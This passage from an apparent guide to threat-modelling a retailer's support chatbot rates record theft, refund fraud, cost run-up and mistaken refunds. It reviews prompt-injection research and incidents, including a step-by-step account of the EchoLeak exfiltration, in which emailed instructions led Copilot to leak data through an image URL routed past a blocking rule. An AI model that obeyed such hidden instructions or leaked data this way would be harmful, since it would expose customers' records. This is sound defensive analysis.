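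Once the analyst fills the gaps, all three drafts turn into the same sentence: an outsider hides instructions in an email, and the chatbot looks up other customers' records and sends them to the outsider, exposing those customers to fraud and leaving the retailer with a data breach. Drafts are duplicates and belong together if a single entry in the retailer's incident log would fit them all. The labels are still worth keeping because they suggest different controls: a filter on incoming email, narrower access to records, or a limit on where the chatbot can send messages.

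Analysts can also merge too many threats into one scenario. A signed-in customer might ask for a neighbour's record in the chat, or the chatbot might confuse two customers with the same name. Both expose customer records, but the source and the way in are different, and a filter on incoming email would stop neither, so each needs its own scenario. By contrast, an outsider who forges a sender address and one who opens a free email account can share a scenario unless the difference would change its rating or the choice of control.

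Written out in this way, the four scenarios look like this:

| Name | Scenario | OWASP 2026 labels | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record theft | An outsider hides instructions in an email, and the chatbot sends them other customers' records, which exposes those customers to fraud and the retailer to the costs of a breach | Prompt injection, excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure | Elevation of privilege, information disclosure |
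| Refund fraud | A signed-in customer uses the chat to talk the chatbot into a refund they are not owed, and the retailer loses the money | Excessive agency, sometimes prompt injection | No good fit if the customer simply lies |
| Cost run-up | Someone sends automated requests through fake or stolen accounts, and the chatbot answers them all, which inflates the retailer's model bill | Unbounded consumption | Denial of service, loosely |
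| Mistaken refund | With no attacker involved, the chatbot misreads an order or a rule in an ordinary chat and pays a refund in error, and the retailer loses the money | Misinformation, excessive agency | None |

Refund fraud is hard to categorize because a customer can lie without giving the model any instructions. If a customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken and the chatbot accepts the claim, the chatbot may have followed the retailer's instructions exactly. Cost run-up fits only loosely under denial of service because the service may keep working normally while the bill grows.

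### What the lists leave out

The poor fits in the table point to gaps in the lists. Some attacks on a chatbot have little to do with the model. A thief who buys a customer's stolen password can sign in and read that customer's orders. A flaw in the chat page might let someone open another customer's conversation by changing a number in the web address. STRIDE covers these attacks, but a team that uses only lists written for language models can miss them. Derner and colleagues, for example, exclude conventional attacks on the infrastructure that hosts the model. The retailer also needs an ordinary web security review, and OWASP has a separate, much older top ten for web applications.

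STRIDE and Derner's taxonomy also leave out accidents, such as a mistaken refund, because both assume an attacker. OWASP's misinformation category comes closer, but it concerns the model's own errors. If the retailer changes its returns policy and nobody updates the system prompt, the chatbot may apply the old rule correctly and still issue refunds it shouldn't. To find mistakes like this, the analyst can go through the permissions table and ask how each tool could cause harm even when nobody intends any.

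General lists rarely include abuse that is specific to one business. A retailer's refunds staff already know that some customers falsely claim a parcel never arrived, or wear a coat once and send it back. A chatbot may make this abuse easier, because a customer can try a story in several chats and see which wording works. Talking to the refunds staff for half an hour would probably add more to the retailer's list than consulting another taxonomy.

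### Why a rank is not a likelihood

OWASP's order rests mostly on practitioners' judgement, so copying it into the likelihood column would not give a direct measure of likelihood. Earlier editions used that judgement alone. The software security company ReversingLabs reports that for 2026 the project combined a vote with records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Only 6,639 of the records had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The vote has three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year to override practitioners' judgement.

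Practitioners rank prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against it so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the low count isn't enough to confirm it. The count would also be low if few people attempted the attack, if victims failed to notice it, or if the classifiers sorted injection cases by their consequences, such as disclosure.

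Invicti reports that practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap for any risk listed. This gives the retailer a reason to take mistaken refunds seriously, even if its security team is more interested in attackers.

Neither votes nor incident counts give a rate, which also depends on how many applications were exposed to each risk. Suppose one category had 600 incidents in a year among 100,000 exposed applications, and another had 60 among 1,000. If no application had more than one incident, the first category affected 0.6 per cent of exposed applications and the second 6 per cent. The second would rank lower by incident count, but an application exposed to both risks would be ten times as likely to have an incident of the second kind.

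Even an accurate average would be of little use for assessing a particular chatbot. Excessive agency is third on OWASP's list. It hardly matters for the retailer's public page, but it contributes to three of the four scenarios for the support chatbot.

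## Rating how likely each threat is

The retailer's analyst next rates how likely each of the four scenarios is. Following NIST, the analyst separately estimates how likely someone is to start the attack and how likely the attack is then to do harm. These estimates need different evidence because, in the case of record theft, the first depends on what strangers intend and the second on how the chatbot behaves.

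The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a critique from a group that promotes quantitative risk analysis, applies this split to denial-of-service attacks on a website. The analyst estimates how often attackers will attack the site and how likely each attack is to take it down. NIST calls the second estimate the likelihood of "adverse impacts", which makes it easy to confuse with the separate question of how much the downtime costs.

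### Which facts answer which question

NIST uses an attacker's intent, targeting and capability to estimate how likely an attack is to start. It uses the attacker's capability and the severity of the weakness to estimate how likely the attack is to do harm. The factors analysts usually consider can be sorted by which of these two estimates they inform.

| Factor | Will someone try? | Will it succeed and do harm? |
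|---|---|---|
| Motive | Yes. A customer gains from a free refund, but few people gain from a retailer's large model bill | Only because a motivated attacker keeps trying |
| Number of possible attackers | Yes. Hundreds of thousands of customers can use the chat | No, though more attackers make more attempts |
| Access | Yes. Anyone can send an email, but only signed-in customers can chat | Yes. The chatbot's permissions determine what an attacker can reach |
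| Skill | Yes. Few people can try an attack that takes expertise | Yes. Skilled attackers succeed more often |
| Ease | Indirectly, because easy attacks attract more people | Yes |
| Detection | Yes. Some people hold back if they fear getting caught | Yes. Staff may stop an attack before it does harm |

Analysts who estimate separately how likely an attack is to be attempted and how likely an attempt is to succeed can mistakenly count the required skill twice. Fewer people will try an attack that takes expertise, so the first estimate goes down. But the people who do try will be experts, so the second estimate should be the success rate of experts.

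NIST combines the two estimates in a table, where an attack that is almost certain to start but highly unlikely to do harm has a "low" overall likelihood. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but if people make 1,000 attempts a year and 1 per cent work, about ten succeed. NIST lets assessors consider frequency when an attack is almost certain to start, and they nearly always should for a chatbot with this many users. The retailer's analyst therefore multiplies the expected number of attempts by the share that succeed before choosing a rating.

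### Why an easy attack may still be unlikely

Some published scales rate a threat as likely just because it is easy to carry out. The New Zealand government's *Assess the likelihood of risks happening* (Digital.govt.nz) rates a risk "almost certain", its top rating, if a weakness is easy to exploit without specialist skills or if the organisation expects the event within one to six months. An attack can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, any of the retailer's customers could ask the chatbot to recite the alphabet backwards 500 times, but hardly anyone has a reason to.

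A difficult attack can still be likely. Stealing the retailer's customer records might take weeks, but a criminal who expects to sell them may think it worthwhile.

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, defines its likelihood levels by time. A high rating means that lacking a particular security control will probably lead to harm in the coming year. Its assessors still consider how easily an attacker could find the weakness, but they use this to judge how likely harm is within that year.

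### Three bands for the retailer

The retailer uses three bands, all for the next twelve months:

| Band | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Low | Less than a 10 per cent chance of happening in the year |
| Moderate | A chance of 10 per cent or more, but expected less than once a year |
| High | Expected at least once a year |

The rating covers all attackers together and includes only completed cases, so a failed attempt at refund fraud doesn't count. "Expected once a year" is an average. If cases occur at random, some years will have two or three and others none, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63 per cent. Moderate therefore covers chances from 10 per cent to about 63 per cent.

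The High rating has no upper limit, so one mistaken refund a year and 5,000 a year are both rated High. The analyst should therefore write the estimated number beside the rating.

The definitions also need to accompany the ratings, because other organisations use the same words differently. On NIST's scale for accidents, an event is "low" if it happens less than once a year but more than once in ten years. The retailer would call almost all such events Moderate.

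### Refund fraud, mistaken refunds and cost run-up

Refund fraud is the easiest threat to rate, and the analyst rates it High. Customers have motive and access, and some already lie about parcels. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attempt at fraud. With 1.2 million conversations a year, that makes 120 attempts, and if one in 20 succeeds, the retailer pays six fraudulent refunds a year. Both rates are guesses, but the rating hardly depends on them. It would fall below High only if there were fewer than one successful fraud a year, which is very hard to believe when the chatbot can't inspect the items customers say are broken.

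A mistaken refund has no attacker, so the rating starts with how often the chatbot makes the error. Nearly every error costs money unless someone catches it in time. If 5 per cent of conversations concern refunds, the chatbot handles 60,000 such cases a year, and an error rate of 1 in 60,000, or about one a year, is enough for a High rating.

Finding no errors in a modest sample of past refunds wouldn't justify a lower rating. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, which would produce 60 mistakes a year, a random sample of 3,000 cases would still contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time. Such a result would therefore be weak evidence against that rate. The analyst rates mistaken refunds High as well.

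A cost run-up attempt would probably succeed, because the chatbot answers whatever it receives and the retailer has not documented any limit on usage. But an attacker would need a supply of fake or stolen accounts and would usually gain nothing. The analyst guesses that a vandal or an extortionist will try once every two to eight years. If nearly every attempt succeeds, that is 0.12 to 0.5 cases a year, which is rated Moderate. The rating should rise if people discover they can use the chatbot as a free general-purpose model, since they would then have a motive.

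### From one attempt to many

Record theft is harder to rate because it depends on how well the model resists instructions hidden in emails. Researchers and developers measure this with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal under stated conditions. A low rate for single attempts can understate the likelihood of theft because an attacker can usually try again.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

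1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99% |

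An attack success rate of 1 per cent is realistic for a defended system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate for tests against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and calls it a meaningful risk.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and it fails when attackers learn. Someone who sees the chatbot refuse one email will word the next one differently. If the first 60 attempts teach an attacker a method that works 20 per cent of the time, the next 40 are almost certain to include a success. A formula that uses the success rate from the first few attempts, which may be near zero, will then underestimate the chance of a successful attack.

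The formula can also give too high an answer, because an average rate may combine easy targets with very hard ones. The table shows how large this error can be by comparing developers' test results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a similar card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

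| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injection attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injection attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks from a public contest | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, attacks from a public contest | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
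| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios |

The last row shows the reason most clearly. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5 per cent of attempts worked in that scenario, so an attacker with 100 tries would almost certainly succeed at least once. No attempt worked in the other 13. The average of 0.54 per cent doesn't describe either kind of scenario, and a retailer with one chatbot needs to know which kind applies to it.

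The formula is still a useful warning against relying on a small p, but the analyst should treat its result as the middle of a wide range. The analyst should set n by estimating how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed and blocked the attacker.

### What a measured success rate depends on

An attack success rate estimates vulnerability only to the family of attacks tested, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) states formally. The choice of attacks can change the rate greatly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The study adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500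 human participants. Over 90 per cent of these attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

Two of these defences work by rearranging or marking the text in the prompt. With a fixed set of known attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1 per cent against them. Their automated search raised this to over 95 per cent by basing each new attack on the response to the previous one, for up to 800 queries in each scenario. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, the attacker did badly at first but improved greatly after a few rounds, a kind of learning the formula leaves out.

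The human contest shows that an attack can be almost certain to succeed eventually even when each attempt is unlikely to work. Often only a few per cent of submissions worked, yet at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of them, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75 per cent. A retailer that expects many independent attackers should therefore worry about the best of them.

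Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. Few criminals would spend as much effort on one retailer. The study also left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because most of its attacks could not succeed against that design. The results are a good reason to distrust a low failure rate measured with a fixed list of attacks, but they are not an estimate of how often a real chatbot will fail.

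The measured success rate of an attack also depends on which attempts are counted. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios by planting instructions in material such as emails, code and web pages. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. But participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submitted attacks was 12.8 per cent.

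Unlike an outsider emailing the retailer, the contest participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and say the results do not represent real-world attack frequencies.

Results for one setting may not carry over to another. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 without additional safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.45 per cent in coding, 0.82 per cent when the model operated a graphical interface, and 29.7 per cent when it used a web browser. The attacks differed between tests, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none of the 1,290 browser attempts succeeded. A retailer that quotes one of these figures should check whether its own chatbot has the same safeguards.

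Developers may not publish a useful figure for many models. VentureBeat compared safety documents from 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results by number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. A test of the retailer's own chatbot, with its own tools and emails, is better evidence than any developer's figure.

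### How often people try

Success rates only measure how often attacks work when tried. There is much less evidence on how often attackers try them, because companies rarely publish what attackers send. The open web is easier to search. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for injected instructions, using 3,963 suspicious phrases. The researchers then checked the matches, since many came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection.

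They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two further search services brought the total to about 15,400. People are therefore already trying prompt injection outside the laboratory, but most of the injections from the crawl had little in common with record theft. Site operators had placed 81 per cent of them on their own pages. Across the whole collection, common aims were to protect content, identify bots or influence what a model says about a product or person. The closest match to a stranger writing to the retailer's inbox is a user posting a comment or similar material on someone else's site, and only 220 of the injections from the crawl came from such users.

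The search could only find injections that used familiar phrases, so the count may miss careful attackers. It also covered web pages, while the retailer's chatbot reads email. Khodayari and colleagues tested some of the injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Compliance reached 8 per cent for smaller models given a page as plain text, but was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure. Most of these instructions are crude, and a criminal with a specific target would probably write more effective ones.

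### Rating record theft

Suppose that in a test of the retailer's own chatbot, 1 per cent of malicious emails extract a customer record. An outsider who sends 100 such emails before anyone notices would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. To allow for the attacker learning between attempts and for the limits of the test, the analyst puts the chance that a serious campaign succeeds at between 40 and 90 per cent.

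The analyst is largely guessing how often such a campaign will happen. Anyone can email the retailer, and customer records can be resold. But an attacker would have to work out that the chatbot can look up records and send email, and has plenty of other companies to target. The analyst assumes one serious campaign every two to three years. That gives 0.13 to 0.45 successful thefts a year, so record theft is rated Moderate for likelihood.

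| Scenario | Likelihood | Main reason | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | High | Many customers have motive and access | Fewer than one successful fraud in 1.2 million conversations |
| Record theft | Moderate | A campaign would probably succeed, but serious ones seem rare | About two serious campaigns a year would make it High |
| Cost run-up | Moderate | The attack is easy but rarely profitable | A way to profit from it, or access without signing in |
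| Mistaken refund | High | The chatbot handles thousands of refund cases | An error rate below 1 in 60,000 |

The estimate here treats record theft as a single event with one chance of success. The section on attack paths breaks the theft into steps, which can show where that chance comes from.

### Why so few incidents are on record

Someone at the retailer may object that Moderate is too high, because nobody there has ever seen a theft of this kind. The incident counts behind OWASP's 2026 list give this objection some support, since prompt injection would have missed the top ten based on those counts. A short record has at least three possible explanations: the risk is low, victims fail to notice the attacks, or attackers have not yet started using them.

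The risk may be low because real attackers face obstacles that testers do not. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Many attackers may also have simpler ways to make money, such as buying stolen passwords.

Poor detection is an equally plausible explanation for a clean record. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Customers would be unlikely to report such an attack, so a retailer that relies on complaints would probably have nothing to record. If monitoring caught one theft in five, the chance of it missing three separate thefts would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so a clean record would be weak evidence that no thefts had happened.

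If attacks are rare only because attackers have not turned to chatbots yet, attacks may become more common even if the retailer's system stays the same. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers who respond to defences by changing their timing, target, resources or method. For example, if customer databases become better protected, attackers could decide that emailing the chatbot is easier.

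The retailer can gather evidence to distinguish between these explanations. It can search old emails for hidden instructions and compare any it finds with the chatbot's record look-ups. It can attack its own chatbot without warning the monitoring staff and count how many attacks they notice. It can also plant decoy customer records with email addresses that nobody else uses, so that any message to those addresses suggests a leak.

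| Evidence | If the risk is low | If detection is poor | If attackers have not turned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of old emails | Attempts that led to nothing | Attempts followed by unexplained look-ups | Few or no attempts |
| Test attacks on the chatbot | Nearly all fail, even after adaptation | Some succeed and staff miss them | Some succeed |
| Decoy records | No messages arrive | Messages arrive | No messages arrive |

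More than one of these explanations can be true. For instance, there might be few attackers at present and nobody able to notice them. Decoys that haven't triggered an alert are also weak evidence if there are only ten among 400,000 records, because a thief who took a few hundred would probably miss them all.

### When to write "unknown"

Digital.govt.nz warns that missing information about frequency does not make a risk unlikely. An analyst without data can still rate a scenario if every reasonable assumption leads to the same band, as with refund fraud. If the assumptions lead to two neighbouring bands, the analyst can choose the higher one and record the uncertainty.

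"Unknown" is the right rating when reasonable assumptions lead to anything from Low to High and nobody has evidence to narrow the range. If the retailer had kept no old emails and had never tested its chatbot, it could reasonably assume anything from one serious campaign in 20 years to three a year, each with a chance of success anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. The estimate would then range from one theft in 400 years to nearly three a year. Choosing Moderate because it is in the middle would wrongly suggest that evidence supported that rating.

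An analyst who rates a likelihood "unknown" should record what test would settle it, who will run the test and when. Otherwise "unknown" can become a permanent way to avoid a difficult rating. If the retailer has to make a launch decision before the test is done, the analyst can treat the likelihood as High for that decision and leave "unknown" in the record.

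## Rating how bad the consequences would be

The retailer's analyst now estimates how much harm each of the four scenarios would do if it happened. Security teams often start from three properties of information. Confidentiality means only people entitled to the information can see it. Integrity means data and transactions are correct and nobody has changed them without permission. Availability means the system works when people need it.

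Record theft damages confidentiality. Refund fraud and mistaken refunds damage integrity because they leave improper payments in the retailer's accounts. A cost run-up is harder to classify. If the chatbot keeps answering customers while the bill grows, confidentiality, integrity and availability may all be intact, but the retailer still loses money.

### From damaged data to harm

The three properties describe harm to data and systems. To compare scenarios, the analyst also has to work out the resulting harm to people and financial loss.

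| Consequence | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Direct losses, investigators, staff time | The retailer pays for a week of automated requests |
| Legal duties | Notices, compensation, fines | The retailer has to tell customers about a breach |
| Safety | Injury or danger to a person | A violent ex-partner learns a customer's new address |
| Privacy | Exposure of personal information, even if nobody loses money | A stranger finds out what a customer bought |
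| Reputation | Customers who leave, and the cost of winning them back | Shoppers stop trusting email from the retailer |

The same kind of failure can have very different consequences depending on what the chatbot is for. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health chatbot that says an adult can safely take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, which could cause poisoning. Equally wrong advice from a video game chatbot might make someone lose a game.

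Legal duties can make a small technical failure expensive. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to report a breach to the regulator and, if the risk to customers is high, to tell them too. The cost then depends partly on how many people's data leaked.

A company can also be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a man who booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate and awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

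Business Law Today notes that the decision did not come from a court, but takes it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, says the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. The booking dates from November 2022, when few companies used language models in customer support. The case is useful evidence about who pays for a chatbot's mistakes, but it provides no evidence of how often language models make them.

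### Whose loss

An event that costs the retailer very little can be serious for a customer. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues therefore score harm to the operator, the users and third parties separately. A table in words does the same job for the retailer:

| Scenario | Retailer | Customers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | Loses the refund | May face stricter checks later | Little effect |
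| Record theft | Pays for the breach and may lose customers | Risk fraud, unwanted contact or danger | Banks may have to cover fraud |
| Cost run-up | Pays the model bill | Lose support if the retailer switches the chatbot off | Little effect |
| Mistaken refund | Loses the refund | One customer gains, unless the retailer asks for the money back | Little effect |

An analysis that considers only the operator can miss some harms completely. Suppose the chatbot handles 60,000 refund cases a year and wrongly refuses 1 in 100 of them, each worth 20 euros. Customers lose 12,000 euros in total and the retailer gains that amount until they complain, so the error would look like a benefit on a scale that measures the retailer's losses.

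The retailer's impact bands do measure only its own losses, over the same twelve months as the likelihood bands:

| Band | Loss in the year if the scenario happens |
|---|---|
| Low | Under 50,000 euros |
| Moderate | 50,000 to 500,000 euros |
| High | Above 500,000 euros |

The analyst records any harm to customers or outsiders next to the impact band. If someone could be in physical danger, whoever decides on the launch should be told, even when the band is Low. The euro amounts suit only this retailer, since a loss of 50,000 euros could close a small shop.

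### What the chatbot can read, change and send

A chatbot's permissions determine the worst harm an attack can cause. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that security researchers at Pen Test Partners had found several flaws in the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. The researchers could alter earlier messages in a conversation and get past the chatbot's safety rules. But the chatbot could do very little at the time, so an attacker had little to gain. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* quotes the researchers' warning that the risk would be greater once such a chatbot could access personal data or account details.

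Researchers from the security company Zenity tested a chatbot that did have such access. They built a replica of a company's customer service agent and connected it to a test copy of Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The agent handed over complete customer records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. No real customer lost anything, and Microsoft, whose software the agent ran on, confirmed that the attack no longer works.

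It is easy to underestimate what a chatbot can send. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could read any email or file that its user could, but it couldn't send email. Researchers at Aim Security still found a way to get data out in January 2025, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. The text reads like an ordinary request to a colleague, so Microsoft's filter misses it.
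2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker. A rule blocked images from unknown websites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

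Because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, the retailer's analyst should check whether the chat window loads images or link previews, and add them to the "can send" column if it does.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The retailer's chatbot has all three, as its permissions table shows.

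Access to records is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose that after a large theft the retailer pays 100,000 euros for investigators and lawyers, plus 2 euros per affected customer for notices and phone calls. If the chatbot could open only the record of the customer in the current conversation, a cheaper internal investigation would be enough.

| | Any of 400,000 records | Current customer's record only |
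|---|---|---|
| Most records at risk | 400,000 | 1 per successful attack |
| Investigation | 100,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Notices and calls | 800,000 euros | 2 euros |
| Total | 900,000 euros | About 10,000 euros |
| Impact | High | Low |

These totals leave out fines, compensation and lost sales, which could only make the first column worse.

The second column depends on how the software identifies the current customer. If it relies on the sender address of an email, an outsider can forge a customer's address, obtain that customer's record, and repeat this with other addresses. The limit works only if the customer has signed in. Even if only one record leaks, the harm to that customer may be as bad as in a large breach.

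### Choices that change the rating

A thief would probably take far fewer than 400,000 records. A theft stopped after 20,000 records would cost the retailer 140,000 euros on the same assumptions, which rates as Moderate. The analyst uses the worst case because the retailer has not documented any limit on how many records the chatbot can look up.

This choice does not match the likelihood rating. The analyst rated record theft Moderate for likelihood by estimating the chance of a theft of any size, and theft of the whole database is less likely. Combining the chance of any theft with the impact of the largest one overstates the risk. The simplest remedy is to write both impacts beside the rating. If the difference could change a decision, the analyst should split the scenario into a small theft and a large one and rate each separately.

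Some scoring methods rate several kinds of impact and then combine them. For EchoLeak, Microsoft rated the impact on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. If high counts as 3, low as 1 and none as 0, the average is 1.3, so a flaw that could expose a company's files looks minor. Taking the highest of the three avoids this, but then an event with one severe effect gets the same rating as an event with three. The retailer can avoid the problem by adding up its losses, which are all in euros.

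The analyst also has to choose whether to rate the cost of one event or the total for the year. One mistaken refund costs at most 50 euros, but 5,000 in a year could cost 250,000 euros, which rates Moderate for impact. The likelihood rating is High in both cases, so the retailer's bands use yearly totals to reflect the difference.

### The four scenarios

The impact of refund fraud is Low. The earlier guess was six successful frauds a year, which would total 300 euros at the 50-euro limit. Even if the limit applies to each refund and every fraudster collects ten, the total is 3,000 euros. Reaching Moderate would take 1,000 50-euro refunds a year, which could happen if someone found a wording that always works and shared it online.

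Mistaken refunds are also rated Low, because even 60 a year would cost at most 3,000 euros. A single cause that affects many cases is more worrying than scattered errors. The chatbot handles about 5,000 refund cases a month. If an outdated returns rule led it to wrongly approve a fifth of them, the loss could reach 50,000 euros in one month.

The impact of a cost run-up depends mostly on how quickly someone notices it. If an attacker sends 40,000 very long messages a day and each costs 50 cents to process, the retailer loses 20,000 euros a day. The impact is Low if staff stop the attack within two days, and Moderate if they stop it after a week, when the loss has reached 140,000 euros. A retailer that finds out only from its monthly invoice could owe 600,000 euros, which is High.

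| Scenario | Estimated loss in the year | Impact | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 300 to 3,000 euros | Low | At least 1,000 full refunds to fraudsters |
| Record theft | 900,000 euros in the worst case | High | Access to the current customer's record only |
| Cost run-up | 140,000 euros | Moderate | Staff notice within two days, or not for a month |
| Mistaken refund | Up to 3,000 euros | Low | An error in 1 of every 60 refund cases |

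### Checking the estimates against real incidents

Past incidents can show whether a worst case is realistic, but news reports often mix harm that happened with harm that researchers showed was possible. Journalists also tend to call any breach at a chatbot company an AI failure, even when the attacker didn't need to trick the model.

McHire, a recruitment site for McDonald's restaurants, is an example of both problems. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry (2025) describe trying prompt injection on Olivia without success. They then found a staff login page and logged in with "123456" as both username and password. When they lowered the ID number of their own test application, the site showed them another applicant's name and contact details. They concluded that anyone with such an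 account could retrieve the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

*Responsible Security Update* (Paradox, 2025) gives a much smaller figure. The researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal information, and nobody else had logged in to the test account since 2019. Paradox also says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal data. The company has an obvious interest in a small number, but both accounts can be broadly right. The 64 million figure estimates what someone could have taken, while five is the number of people whose details the researchers viewed. Paradox could give that count only because it had login records. Without them, a company may have to treat every record as stolen and pay to notify the people affected.

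The theft of data through Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft, caused harm on a large scale. Companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases using tokens, which are digital keys that let one program log in to another. The Record's news report *Salesloft* says a hacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, between March and June 2025. The hacker later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

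Google knew of at least 700 victims. At one of them, the investment service Wealthsimple, the thieves accessed customers' government IDs and social insurance numbers but stole no funds. Most of the affected companies used Drift for customer support information, and several warned that any password a customer had shared in a support request was no longer safe. The thieves also stole tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

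SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft denied the theft resulted from a weakness in Drift. The thieves did not need to trick a language model, because the tokens gave them the chatbot's permissions directly. Similarly, a thief who stole the login for the retailer's chat software could read all 400,000 records, even if the chatbot had a perfect defence against prompt injection. The worst case is the same for both attacks because both exploit the chatbot's permission to look up records.

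| Incident | Harm that happened | Harm that researchers showed was possible | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No known victims | Theft of whatever a user's Copilot could read | The model obeyed an email, and ordinary web controls let the data out |
| McHire | Researchers saw five applicants' details, according to Paradox | Access to some 64 million records | A weak password and a missing access check |
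| Drift | Thieves took data from at least 700 victims | Not applicable, since the theft was real | Stolen tokens |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | One customer paid too much for a flight | Not applicable | A wrong answer from a chatbot of unknown type |

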